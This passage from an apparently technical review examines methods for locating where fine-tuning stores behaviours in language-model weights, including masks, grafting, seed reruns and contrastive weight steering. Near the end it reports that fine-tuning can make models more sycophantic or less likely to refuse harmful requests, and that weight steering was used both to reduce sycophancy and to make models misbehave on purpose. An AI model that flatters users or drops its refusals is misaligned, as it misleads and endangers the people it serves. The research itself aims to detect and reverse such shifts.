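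*Localize-and-Stitch* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the search so that it can combine models fine-tuned on different tasks. The scores define the mask directly, as in the procedure above, and a penalty on mask size replaces early stopping. On twelve language tasks, masks covering 1% of the weights recovered 99% of the fine-tuned performance. These masks are about 100 times as large as the grafts.

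For most pairs of tasks, fewer than 5% of the weights in at least one mask were in both. He et al. call this overlap minimal, but two random masks that each keep a share p of the weights have an expected overlap of about p/(2 − p). For p = 1%, that is 0.5%, so an overlap of 4% would be eight times the chance level. The masks for four sentiment tasks overlapped by more than 10%, and their shared weights had changed in nearly the same direction.

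Some of the overlap between masks may come from the kind of weight they select rather than the task. He and colleagues found that the masks favour layer normalization parameters, which rescale the signals between parts of the network. RoBERTa-base has only about 38,000 of these parameters, while a 1% mask has around a million entries, so they can't make up most of the mask. But if two unrelated masks both included all of them, the overlap would be about 2%. A fair baseline would use random masks with as many entries from each kind of weight as the learned masks have.

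Tasks can interfere with each other even when their masks are disjoint. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, randomly divided the weights of an image model into eight equal groups and trained each of eight tasks on its own group. The separate models averaged 89.8% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the eight deltas together kept only 76.6% of the separate models' accuracy, almost the same as the 77.0% kept by ordinary deltas that changed the same weights. The tasks interfered through the network's activations.

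The main method in that paper, TALL-masks, recovers one task from a sum of deltas without gradient descent. Let τ be one task's delta and T the sum over all tasks. Keeping an entry of T leaves an error of |T − τ|, and dropping it leaves an error of |τ|. The method therefore keeps an entry when

|τ| ≥ λ|T − τ|,

where λ is a threshold tuned on validation data for each task. If τ is 0.3 and the other tasks contribute −0.1, T is 0.2 and, with λ = 1, the entry stays. If the others contribute 0.5, it goes.

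On 20 image tasks, the summed delta averaged 60.6%, applying the masks raised this to 90.6%, and the separate models averaged 91.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that summing the deltas hides each task's information but doesn't erase it. However, the rule is designed to reproduce the whole of τ, including any drift, so it separates one task from the others but doesn't separate the relevant part of a delta from the rest.

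### Gating rows and columns of an SFT delta

*Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* learns a more restricted mask. Each row and each column of a delta matrix has a gate, and an entry applies only if both its gates are open, so opening half the rows and half the columns applies a quarter of the entries. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 gates instead of one score for each of its 16.8 million entries, but the mask can't select an arbitrary set of entries.

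The gates are exactly 0 or 1 every time the model runs, so there is no separate rounding step. The gradient calculation treats them as sigmoids, an approximation called the straight-through estimator. The investigator sets a limit on how much the task loss may rise, and the program adjusts the penalty λ during training to close as many gates as possible within that limit.

The method also keeps training the delta while it learns the gates. The paper calls the result a carrier, a part of the network built to hold the behaviour. It tests three behaviours on four chat models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using 5,000 training examples each. In the table, sparsity is the share of the mask that is closed, and the last column is calculated from the reported scores.

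| Behaviour | Sparsity | Share of the fine-tuning effect kept |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "I don't know" | 38–78% | 97.5–100% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 59–84% | 91–97% |
| Writing in a Shakespearean style | 30–55% | 28–66% |

The paper infers that style is spread more widely through the network than the other behaviours. But the style runs allowed the loss to rise by only 1%, while most of the others allowed 30%, and a tighter limit by itself leaves more gates open. The smallest model offers a fairer comparison because its refusal and style runs both had a 1% limit. Its masks were 74% sparse for refusal and 41% sparse for style, which supports the inference for that model.

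In the 8-billion-parameter model, two versions of the search stopped at 28% and 34% sparsity when the refusal delta was frozen, while training the delta and the gates together reached 81%. The small carrier therefore comes largely from the second round of training, and its size is weak evidence of how the original delta stored the behaviour. The frozen result is only an upper limit on the size needed, since a better search or a mask over single entries might yield a smaller carrier.

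The paper describes the carrier as necessary by construction, because every weight outside it has its base value. The same is true of any complete delta, since removing all of it restores the base model. This doesn't show that each part of the carrier is necessary, or that the first fine-tuned model depended on the same weights.

Constructing a smaller delta can still reduce side effects. Ordinary fine-tuning to teach Mistral 7B to refuse harmful requests lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 59.8 to 50.1. The carrier version scored 57.0 and refused 97.5% of harmful test requests, compared with 100% after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore damaged general knowledge more than was necessary to teach refusal.

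"Reversible" in the title refers to a learned sequence of input vectors that pushes the carrier's activations toward those of the base model. In six comparisons, this sequence brought carrier models closer to the base than it brought ordinary fine-tuned models. The paper attributes the difference to the carrier's structure. However, a model with most of its delta gated off could start closer to the base, so part of the gap may have existed before the intervention. Interpreting the result therefore also requires the starting distances.

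### A mask that undoes factual edits

A mask can also test whether weights are necessary for a behaviour, by searching for those whose removal makes it disappear. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) did this for ROME and MEMIT, two methods that edit facts in a language model. Each calculates a change to one or a few feed-forward matrices so that, for example, the model says Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium.

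A single mask was trained on thousands of different edits. For each example, the edited matrix was swapped in and only the mask was updated. The loss rewarded the original answer over the edited one, kept the model's other predictions close to the original model's, and penalized removing more than 10% of the matrix's weights. The mask was then applied to edits of facts not used in training.

| Editing method | Model | Weights removed from the matrix | Unseen edits reversed | Top prediction matches original model |
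|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

An edit counts as reversed if the model preferred the original answer to the edited one. The ROME masks also reversed edits to kinds of fact absent from training, 77% of them in GPT-2 XL and 59% in the Llama model.

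These results are good evidence that the edits left the original facts recoverable. The mask received no information about the unseen facts, so the right answers must have come from the rest of the network. Holmov and colleagues argue that the edits work by producing a strong signal that draws attention from later layers and suppresses the original fact. In both models they examined, the mask removed most of this excess attention.

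The mask mostly avoids the largest weight changes. In GPT-2 XL, only 18% of the removed weights had changed by a large amount. The reported size of the edit is 18.5 over the whole matrix and 1.85 at the masked positions. If these figures are vector lengths, as their size suggests, the masked tenth of the weights accounts for about 1% of the edit's squared length, compared with about 10% for a random tenth. For the Llama model, the same calculation gives about 2%.

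The mask sets weights to zero instead of returning them to their base values. Where the edit changed a weight only slightly, zeroing it mostly removes its original value. The mask may therefore disable parts of the model that the edits use, without removing much of the edits themselves. In a separate test on the largest edited weights, setting them to zero reversed far more edits than restoring their original values did.

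Restoring the base values at the masked positions would distinguish the two explanations. If the edits survived, the mask would have found weights the edits depend on, but not the relevant part of the delta. The mask does need fewer weights than selection by size, which required zeroing the largest changes, in about 30% of the weights, to reverse more than 90% of the edits.

Holmov and colleagues also applied the mask while making new edits with ROME, and ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They take this as proof that edits need the masked weights. But the mask damages the layer that ROME edits, so the comparison also needs random masks that remove the same number of weights of similar size.

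### Does a mask find a behaviour or create it?

Mask training sets each weight to either its base value or its fine-tuned value, whereas ordinary training can set it to any value. This severely restricts each weight, but with millions of weights it still leaves an enormous number of possible models, including some that behave in ways neither the base model nor the fine-tuned one does.

Suppose a toy network multiplies its input x by the sum of five weights, whose base values are all zero. Adding the random, untrained update (0.7, −0.4, 0.3, −0.9, 0.2) makes the network output −0.1x. A mask that keeps only the first and third entries makes it output exactly x. The mask created this behaviour from random numbers, but the two entries it kept might look like where the network stored it.

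The same can happen at scale. One-bit storage often works because the signs of a delta carry most of the information needed to produce the behaviour. If the entries of a random update all have the same size, a mask that keeps only those whose signs match the real delta will keep about half of them. If each entry is twice the average size of a real one, the selected entries reproduce the real update on average. Under the assumptions used earlier for one-bit storage, the relative damage is about 1/ρ_sign, or 0.2% for a delta with a ρ_sign of 474. A null update only about 1.6 times as long as the real one would therefore contain a nearly perfect copy of it.

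An optimizer would still have to find the right signs, which it gets from the gradient. An entry's score rises when the entry points in a direction that reduces the loss, and ordinary training uses the same information.

Testing on held-out data detects memorization, but it can't show whether fine-tuning or mask training created a behaviour, because a behaviour created by mask training can generalize to new inputs just as well. Memorization is still a real danger, since choosing 8,500 weights out of 85 million takes about 125,000 bits, far more than the labels of a few thousand examples contain.

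A useful first control is to compare the learned mask with random masks of equal density, as Panigrahi and colleagues did. As in the earlier tests, the random masks should also match the learned mask in the size of the changes and the kinds of weight they select. But because the random masks aren't trained, their failure doesn't rule out that the optimizer assembled the behaviour while training the learned mask. A stronger control trains a second mask on a sign-flipped null update, with the same data, number of steps and size limit. If that mask works too, the contents of the real delta weren't needed to produce the behaviour.

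Another control is to learn a mask for a behaviour that the fine-tuned model doesn't have. For a delta from mathematics training, the target might be answering in rhyme, provided that neither the base model nor the fine-tuned model rhymes on the test questions. If the learned mask produces rhyming answers, the search can create behaviours under these conditions. If it doesn't, the result would support the view that the original search found the mathematics skill, but only if rhyming is about as easy to learn. Testing several absent behaviours of different difficulty would make the evidence more convincing.

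The amount of data used to learn the mask also matters, because the data alone could teach the skill. He et al. report that their search can work with as few as eight examples per task. If fine-tuning the base model on the same eight examples scores much lower than the mask, most of the skill must come from the delta. If it scores equally well, the examples alone could have taught the skill.

An investigator should also repeat the search on the same delta with different starting scores and a different order of examples. If two masks work equally well but overlap only as much as chance predicts, being in either mask is weak evidence that a weight matters. High overlap makes the selection more trustworthy, but two searches that both start from the largest changes will overlap for that reason alone. High overlap also doesn't rule out that the search created the behaviour, since it could do so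 in the same place each time.

The final control tests whether the selected entries are necessary by applying only the complement, θ₀ + (1 − m)⊙Δ. If the mask selects 0.01% of entries, the behaviour is quite likely to survive, since the complement still contains nearly all of Δ. Learning a second mask inside the complement, then a third in what remains, gives a rough idea of how many separate selections can produce the behaviour.

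### Training a random 1% of the weights

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, choose the mask at random and train only the weights inside it. The name refers to the 2018 lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network contains a small subnetwork, or "winning ticket", that can learn the task as well as the whole network. Finding one usually requires repeated pruning. Adewuyi and colleagues propose that pretrained language models contain so many of these subnetworks for RLVR that almost any random mask will select one.

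Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics or on sorting names alphabetically. For each main setting, they drew 20 random masks, each selecting 1% of the weights in every tensor, and trained only those weights. Nearly all the masks matched or beat full training. In a sample of five masks per model, pairs overlapped by 0.5% on average, the amount expected by chance. Training only the first or last layer with the same 1% budget did worse than using a random mask.

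Performance stayed close to full training with as few as about 0.05% of the weights, but fell sharply at 0.01%. Training also collapsed more often with masks than without. The runs lasted only 100 to 150 steps, so part of the gain in mathematics may come from easy changes, such as putting the final answer in the required format. Longer or harder training might need more weights.

The masked runs needed much higher learning rates. Full training used 10⁻⁶, 1% masks used 10⁻⁴, and 0.1% masks used 10⁻³, so the learning rate times the share of trained weights was the same in each case. This would be expected if the effects of the weight changes add up and Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, because a hundredth of the weights must then move a hundred times as far to have the same effect. The delta from a 1% mask would then be about ten times as long as the delta from full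 training. DARE lengthens a delta by the same factor when it keeps 1% of the entries.

Adewuyi and colleagues explain their result with the Fisher matrix. RLVR changes the model's predictions only slightly at each step, and they argue that only a few directions in weight space strongly affect those predictions. If each of those directions involves many weights, a random subset of weights can move the model along all of them. They estimate from the gradients of one run that about 44 directions matter.

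The general idea is plausible, but the estimate is weak evidence for it. It comes from 150 gradient vectors, which can't span more than 150 directions even if more matter. The theory also requires only somewhat more than 44 trainable weights, but the smaller model's performance fell sharply at about 49,000. The number of directions therefore doesn't explain where the threshold lies, although the theory does predict that more weights give a better approximation.

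Equal task scores don't imply equal side effects either. Adewuyi and colleagues suspect that random masks cause more forgetting than full training does, because they can select weights that RLVR would normally leave almost unchanged, but they leave the question to future work.

### Where a behaviour can be learned and where a delta stores it

The random-mask experiments test which of the base model's weights could learn a behaviour, while grafting starts from a finished delta and looks for the entries that already produce the behaviour.

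| | Learning test | Storage test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights inside the mask | Train them from their base values | Copy their values from the fine-tuned model |
| Weights outside the mask | Keep at base values | Keep at base values |
| Success shows that | These weights are able to learn the behaviour | These changes are sufficient for the behaviour |

The same mask can work for training but fail when applied to a finished delta. Training a random 1% of the weights, with the rest fixed, can be enough to learn a mathematics task. But keeping a random 1% of a finished delta may preserve only about 1% of its effect, as with random pruning without rescaling.

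Panigrahi and colleagues trained only the bias terms of RoBERTa, about 0.1% of its parameters, and got nearly the same accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning on four tasks. But when they grafted only the biases from an ordinary fine-tuned model into the base model, the skill did not carry over well. Ordinary fine-tuning had put the necessary changes in other parameters, although the biases alone could have been trained to do the tasks.

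Successfully retraining a selected subset of weights is weak evidence that the subset is special. Panigrahi and colleagues reset the weights in their learned masks, trained only those weights, and reached 87.4% on the question-answering task, compared with 84.7% for the graft. They conclude that the selected weights form a meaningful subnetwork. But Adewuyi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and Zhang in which training a random 0.001% of the weights matched full supervised fine-tuning on language tasks. The grafting study's better evidence is that its learned masks beat random ones without retraining.

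The same objection applies to the experiment in which Mukherjee and colleagues retrained only the weights that reinforcement learning had visibly changed. Those subsets were much larger than 1%, so random subsets of the same size might well have learned the task too.

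## Repeating the training run with other seeds and control data

The methods so far decompose the delta of a single run. That delta is the sum of what the training recipe always produces and what this run happened to add, so editing it cannot separate the two. Someone who has the recipe can train again with another seed to see what recurs, then train on altered data, such as scrambled labels, to test whether the recurring part is related to the behaviour.

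### The shared part and the seed part

Suppose that run s produces the delta

Δₛ = C + Eₛ,

where C is the same in every run and Eₛ depends on the seed. Assume that the seed parts average to zero over many runs, are independent of one another and have about the same length. In a network with millions of weights, they are then almost perpendicular to each other and to C. The dot product of two deltas is therefore close to ‖C‖², and their cosine is

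κ ≈ ‖C‖² / (‖C‖² + ‖E‖²).

Two runs are enough to estimate what fraction of an update's squared length is shared, but not to identify the shared changes. A cosine of 0.25 between the two updates means that a quarter is shared.

Averaging the deltas of k runs leaves C at full strength and divides the squared length of the seed part by k. The shared fraction rises to

kκ / (1 + (k − 1)κ).

| Cosine between two runs | Shared in one run | Average of 4 runs | Average of 12 runs | Runs needed for 80% |
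|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | 2.6% | 10% | 24% | 150 |
| 0.07 | 7% | 23% | 47% | 54 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 57% | 80% | 12 |
| 0.36 | 36% | 69% | 87% | 8 |

The first cosine comes from the brain-encoding models, and 0.07 and 0.36 are the lowest and highest values from the LoRA runs on mathematics. When the cosine is near 0.07, averaging takes a lot of compute.

Single entries are harder to estimate than the total. If the deltas from any two runs have a cosine of 0.25, the shared change is the same size in every entry, and the seed-specific parts are normally distributed, then an entry of one delta has the same sign as the shared change 72% of the time. This rises to 88% for the average of four runs and 98% for the average of twelve. Keeping only the weights that moved the same way in all twelve runs is also unsafe, because about one weight in 2,048 would pass by chance, or nearly half a million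 in a model with a billion weights.

A third run lets us check the assumptions, because if they hold, every pair of runs should have about the same cosine. If the runs agree within groups but not between them, the recipe has more than one kind of solution, and an average over all the runs may describe none of them.

The part that runs share also depends on what the investigator varies. Nikolich and colleagues trained one model on all the sampled answers to a set of mathematics problems and another on only the correct ones. With the same seed, the two deltas had a cosine of 0.996, whereas the cosine between deltas from two seeds of one method never exceeded 0.36. Much of the apparent agreement between the methods therefore came from their common random start. Raising the learning rate tenfold made the delta only about three times as long, but turned it so far that its cosine with the original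 was about 0.55. C is therefore specific to a recipe with all its settings, and another recipe for the same skill could have a different C.

### Agreement in function

Runs can agree much more closely in their predictions than in their weights, as the brain-encoding models did. If we apply the same decomposition to them, the seed part makes up about 97% of the weight update's squared length but only about 7% of the change in the predictions. Their scores, the correlations between predicted and measured brain responses, hardly varied from about 0.33. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* estimates from 15 seeds that a difference in score above 0.00077 is larger than seed variation.

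Comparing functions also works when the weights have no common coordinates. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) fine-tuned six image–text models with different architectures, each of which scores how well an image matches a text, on eight tasks. They recorded how much fine-tuning changed each score for a fixed set of images and texts. This gave a table of the same shape for every model, so they could compare the tables directly.

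Tables for the same task from different models had an average cosine of 0.473, compared with 0.227 for different tasks from the same model. The cosines between different tasks varied widely. Two tasks on satellite and aerial images reached 0.573, while recognizing cars and recognizing scenes had a cosine of −0.149. On average, the task determined the change in function more than the model did, but tables for two similar tasks can agree more than tables for the same task from different models do on average.

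Park and Cho also write each table as a shared part plus a residual that depends on the model. A cosine of 0.473 implies that the residual is slightly longer than the shared part. They then edited one model so that its scores changed according to another model's table. When they combined two tasks in this way, the edited model gained 74% to 80% of what it would have gained from its own tables. Random tables of the same size produced no gain. The edit is in effect a sufficiency test, and it is better evidence than the cosine that the agreement between models matters for the task. However, it tests the change in function and doesn't locate the weights responsible.

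### How LoRA's random start separates the runs

The random start of A explains much of the disagreement between LoRA updates BA. Let G be the gradient of the loss for the full weight matrix. The gradient for B, which starts at zero, is then GAᵀ, so the first step of gradient descent gives B = −ηGAᵀ and

Δ = −ηG AᵀA.

Full fine-tuning would have given an update of −ηG. LoRA multiplies that update on the input side by AᵀA, which differs from run to run, and leaves the output side unchanged.

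Suppose the only change the task needs is for inputs along a direction v to produce an output along u. Every run's delta then has the same output direction u, but its input direction is AᵀAv instead of v. For a matrix with n inputs and a LoRA of rank r, the expected cosine between two runs' deltas is about r/(n + r). With n = 4,096 and r = 16, that is 0.004, so the deltas look unrelated even though both runs learned from the same gradient.

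Both runs nevertheless respond to the input v in the same direction, u, with a strength proportional to ‖Av‖², which is always positive. Further training can correct any difference in strength by rescaling B. The runs differ in how they respond to unrelated inputs. For an unrelated input as long as v, the response is typically 1/√r times as strong as the response to v, or 25% for r = 16. Averaging four runs halves this unwanted response and leaves the response to v unchanged. Averaging is the right treatment in this example because the seed-dependent part of the update is purely a side effect.

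The measurements on mathematics fit this account, since the two runs shared their strongest output directions but not their strongest input directions. The cosine between the whole deltas also rose with the learning rate, as we should expect if a higher rate moves A, which is also trained, further from its random start toward the inputs that the task uses.

Giving every run the same A removes this source of variation, which helps for studying the effect of data order. But the runs then agree partly because they share A, so a high cosine similarity between their updates no longer shows that the data determined the update.

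Full fine-tuning has no random factor of this kind, but its runs still differ. Altaf trained the full attention and feed-forward matrices of two small models twice on each of several kinds of text, changing both the seed and the text sample between runs. For each matrix, Altaf measured the overlap between the 16 strongest output directions of the two deltas, which is 1 if they span the same space and 0.02 to 0.04 if they are random. The overlap was 0.26 to 0.32 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.34 to 0.51 in SmolLM2-360M, well above chance but far from full agreement.

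### Re-running a released recipe

People who study a released model usually have only one weight update from its training recipe, so they cannot tell how typical that update is. OLMo 2 1B is an exception because its developers published the DPO recipe, the data and the starting checkpoint. Shiromani's two reruns of that stage used different data orders and took 8.6 hours each on two GPUs.

| Measure | Released delta | First rerun | Second rerun |
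|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved (% of weight norm) | 0.0852 | 0.0859 | 0.0855 |
| Leverage | 1,452 | 1,447 | 1,504 |
| ρ_sign | 1,012 | 1,118 | 1,157 |
| ρ_sign after rounding to bf16 | 1,012 | 1,018 | 1,040 |

The reruns reproduced the size of the released update and its leverage. The remaining gap in ρ_sign nearly disappeared when Shiromani rounded the reruns to bf16, the format of the released files, so the storage format explains it. These properties of the released model therefore don't come from a lucky seed or an unpublished step.

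None of these measures compares the directions of the deltas. Shiromani describes the agreement in ρ_sign as agreement in "sign structure", but ρ_sign measures how strongly the entries of one delta reinforce each other, not whether two deltas have the same signs. In the two-weight model with equal inputs, the deltas (1, 0) and (0, 1) agree on every measure in the table even though they are perpendicular.

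The three cosines between the deltas would show whether the released delta is a typical product of the recipe in direction as well as size. It is typical if it is about as close to each rerun as the reruns are to each other. If it is further away, the original run differed in some way that these totals don't reflect.

### The rerun band

Distances between runs can also serve as a yardstick for the distance between a fine-tuned model and its base. Chen and colleagues turned this into a protocol. They measure internal activity rather than weights, using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a model's internal signals into features of which only a few are active at once. On 500 pieces of ordinary text, they record which features in layer 14 of Qwen3-1.7B are active together with which features in layer 22, and keep the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two models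 is 1 minus the number of links that both have, divided by the number that at least one has. The protocol then has four steps:

1. Train k models with the same recipe and different seeds.
2. Build the map of links for the base and for each trained model.
3. Measure the distance between every pair of trained models. The range of these distances is the rerun band.
4. Measure the distance from the base to each trained model, and count how many of these distances exceed every distance in the band.

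| Training | Distances between runs | Distances from the base | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

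The DPO and GRPO runs also used Qwen3-1.7B. The SFT and DPO runs used LoRA, and the GRPO runs trained all the weights. For SFT on Qwen3-1.7B, the fifth distance belongs to a checkpoint that is not one of the four runs in the band.

SFT clearly moved the model further than a change of seed did. The DPO distances lie at the edge of the band, so small differences decide how many runs fall outside it. Rebuilding a map on another type of GPU changed it by about as much as a new seed did. In an earlier version, Chen and colleagues had mixed GPU types and found 0, 2 and 4 of the four DPO runs outside the band as the number of steps rose. That looked like a growing effect of training, but they withdrew the claim after rebuilding all the maps on one type of GPU.

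None of the GRPO distances exceeded the band, although GRPO had improved the model's accuracy on its task. This may be partly because the band is unusually wide, since the runs differed in length (100 to 300 steps) and one had a different reward. Another possible reason is that the maps came from ordinary text rather than the task.

### What k runs can certify

A small number of runs limits the statistical conclusion, however far the SFT models are from the base. The null hypothesis is that the base is like one more run of the recipe, so k runs give k + 1 interchangeable models. The test is whether the base is the odd one out, further from every other model than the others are from each other.

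At most one model can be the odd one out. If models X and Y both were, then for any third model Z, X would have to be further from Z than Y is, and Y further from Z than X is, which is impossible. Each of the k + 1 models is equally likely to be the odd one out, so the probability that the base is the odd one out is at most 1/(k + 1).

Four runs therefore can't give a p-value below 1/5. The six pairwise distances between them don't lower this limit, because they all come from the same four runs. Chen and colleagues report that the SFT distance is 17.8 standard deviations beyond the band's mean, and they rightly treat this figure as a description rather than a basis for a p-value. Reaching p = 0.05 takes 19 runs, all outside the band. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs, and all of them were outside, which gives p ≤ 1/21.

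Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. After 29 steps, all four SFT models were further from the base than any of the four DPO models. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, and only two put the four largest distances in the same group, so the probability of complete separation under the null hypothesis is at most 1/35. This shows that the two recipes differ, but the loss function may not be the reason, since the DPO runs also used a tenth of SFT's learning rate.

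The band has a second limitation, which more runs do not remove. In the shared-plus-seed model, each update is the sum of a shared part C and a seed-specific part E. The squared distance from the base to a run is ‖C‖² + ‖E‖², and the squared distance between two runs is 2‖E‖². The first is larger only if the shared part makes up more than half of the update's squared length. If the band were applied to weights, a recipe whose runs have a cosine of 0.25 would always fall inside its own band, even though the shared part makes up a quarter of each update's squared length.

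Something similar holds for the maps of links, where the distances themselves add up as long as few links change. If the five GRPO runs had changed unrelated links, they would be roughly 0.07 apart, about twice their distance from the base, but they are only 0.035 to 0.039 apart. By this rough calculation, the runs share about half of the links that GRPO changed, compared with about 70% for SFT. A result inside the band is therefore poor evidence that training left no reproducible change, and Chen and colleagues likewise call it a non-detection.

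The calculation may overstate the shared part. Some links barely rank among the strongest 10,000, and almost any change to the weights could remove them, so different runs would lose the same links for reasons unrelated to the training. Null updates, which are random weight changes of matching size, would test for this. If they remove the same links, those links are fragile and the agreement between runs doesn't come from the training recipe.

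### Shared changes that the behaviour does not need

Even a change that appears in every run can be drift. Altaf tested this by running DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, starting from an SFT version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and then repeating the run with the chosen and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. The control model was trained on the same text for the same number of steps, but the labels contained no consistent preference to learn.

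On about 190 held-out pairs, the DPO model preferred the better answer 65% of the time, and a second run with a different seed did so 74% of the time. The model trained on control data was at chance, with 51%. The DPO and control updates nevertheless looked alike. They had the same length, and their stable ranks were 0.053 and 0.055 of the maximum. Their 16 strongest output directions had an overlap of 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between the two DPO runs.

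The directions common to the two real runs also appeared in the control, where the model learned no preference. An investigator who compared only the real runs might have attributed these directions to the learned preference. The comparison with the control is not quite even, though, because the control shared all its text with the first DPO run and had the right labels for half the pairs, while the second seed used a different sample of pairs.

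The overlap also ignores signs. At the start of DPO, swapping the two answers in a pair exactly reverses the gradient for that pair. If Altaf had swapped the answers in every pair, the first gradient step would have been reversed, but its overlap with the real one would still have been 1. Two updates can therefore use the same output directions to do opposite things, or to do unrelated things with different inputs. The experiment shows that the choice of output directions is not specific to the preference, but the preference could still lie in the signs and the input directions. Comparing the cosine between the real delta and the control with the cosine between the two real deltas would test that.

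Other comparisons in the same paper suggest how much of the agreement between runs doesn't depend on the kind of training text. Updates from different kinds of text, such as instructions and Wikipedia articles, overlapped by 0.20 to 0.22 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and by 0.12 to 0.13 in SmolLM2-360M. After subtracting the overlap expected by chance, these overlaps are about 70% as large as those between runs on the same kind of text in the Qwen model, and about a quarter as large in SmolLM2. At least in the Qwen model, many of the recurring directions appear regardless of the kind of text used.

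Reproducible changes can also be harmful. In the experiments by Nikolich and colleagues, the model solved 94.0% of grade-school mathematics problems before training and 87.6% after SFT. In the main comparison, all five methods that trained on all the sampled answers or a selection of them scored 87% to 88%. The damage therefore probably comes from something these methods share, and averaging over seeds would preserve it.

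Chen and colleagues tested whether the changes that SFT reliably makes affect what the model does. Corrupting the features whose links appeared only after SFT changed the model's output 12 times as much, on average, as corrupting matched random features. This isn't enough to show that SFT built a new mechanism, because at two of the three map sizes tested, the importance of these features relative to features linked only in the base model was lower in the fine-tuned model than in the base model. The third size failed a quality check set in advance. They therefore claim a reproducible change in structure but do not claim a change in mechanism.

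### Subtracting fine-tunes for opposite behaviours

Averaging cannot remove drift that recurs in every run, but subtraction can. Contrastive weight steering fine-tunes the same base model twice, once to show a behaviour and once to show its opposite, and subtracts one delta from the other. Anything that both runs changed in the same way cancels. To see what this gains, write the shared part as D + R, where D is drift that any fine-tune of this kind would produce and R is the change that produces the behaviour. If training for the opposite behaviour gives D − R, then

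½(Δ₊ − Δ₋) = R + ½(E₊ − E₋).

Suppose D is 15% of an update's squared length, R is 10% and the seed part is the other 75%. Two runs for the same behaviour then have a cosine of 0.25. The table gives squared lengths in units of one run's total.

| Estimate | D | R | Seed part | R as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 10% |
| Average of 24 runs | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 36% |
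| Half the difference of one pair | 0 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 21% |
| Average over 12 pairs | 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 76% |

Averaging reduces only the seed noise, so without subtraction, no number of runs would raise the share of R above 40%. Subtraction with a single pair of runs removes D but leaves a lot of seed noise. Using averaging and subtraction together works much better than using either alone.

The two runs in a pair should also share their random start and prompt order, so that more of the seed part cancels. Nikolich and colleagues compared two methods at one seed and found a cosine of 0.996 between the deltas, which means they differed by only about 9% of their length. With different seeds, the difference would have been longer than either delta and almost entirely seed noise. A shared start does not remove all the seed noise, because the random A matrix in a LoRA run distorts even the wanted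 change, so averaging over pairs with different starts is still useful.

Fierro and Roger proposed contrastive weight steering in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025) and used it to reduce sycophancy and to deliberately make models misbehave. They compared it with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. Weight steering often generalised better to new kinds of prompt before it harmed general abilities. Fine-tuning on particular tasks made some models more sycophantic or less likely to refuse harmful requests. Subtracting the weight direction for the unwanted behaviour partly reversed these side effects and kept the gains on the task. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that comparing a new update with a direction for "evil" behaviour can reveal when fine-tuning has made a model broadly misaligned.

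These results show that the difference between two deltas can be sufficient to control a behaviour, but not that everything in the difference is relevant to it. The difference also contains seed noise and any accidental contrast between the two datasets. For instance, if the sycophantic answers are longer than the frank ones, applying the difference will also change the length of answers. A useful control is to take the difference between two deltas trained for the same behaviour with different seeds, and scale it to the same norm as the original difference. Any effect of this control difference comes from noise.

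The subtraction can also remove something useful. In Musat's version of the two-weight model, training toward the target 2 took the weights from (−1, 1) to (1, 1), a delta of (2, 0). With the opposite target, −2, the weights would end at (−1, −1), a delta of (0, −2). Half the difference between the two deltas is (1, 1), exactly the change the training example required, and half their sum is (1, −1), the drift caused by weight decay.

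The subtraction removed the slide, which the model needed to add two different numbers. Adding only (1, 1) to the base gives the weights (0, 2), and for the inputs 3 and 1 that model outputs 2 instead of 4. The training example doesn't reveal this error, so judged by that example alone, the subtraction separated relevant change from drift perfectly. Similarly, two opposite fine-tunes of a language model may both teach it to follow a format that the behaviour depends on, and the subtraction would then discard the format.

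### When averaging discards a working solution

All these calculations treat the seed part as noise around a common solution. But each run may instead have found a solution of its own. Suppose that a network outputs

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₁₂b₁₂)x,

with all weights close to zero at the start, and that the target is x. Any one pair can do the whole job by growing to aᵢ = bᵢ = 1, and small random differences decide which pair grows. If twelve runs each use a different pair, their deltas are perpendicular. The estimated shared fraction is zero, so the decomposition labels every change as seed-specific, although each delta produces the behaviour completely.

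In the average of the twelve deltas, every weight is 1/12 and every product is 1/144, so the output is only x/12. Subtracting the average from one of the deltas leaves a remainder that outputs 11x/12, so the part treated as noise contains nearly all of that run's solution. Multiplying the average by √12, or about 3.5, restores the full output here, so an average that fails should be tested at several strengths.

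Rescaling does not always help. If the output is a·b·x, then setting (a, b) to either (1, 1) or (−1, −1) gives x. Their average is (0, 0), which gives zero however much it is rescaled.

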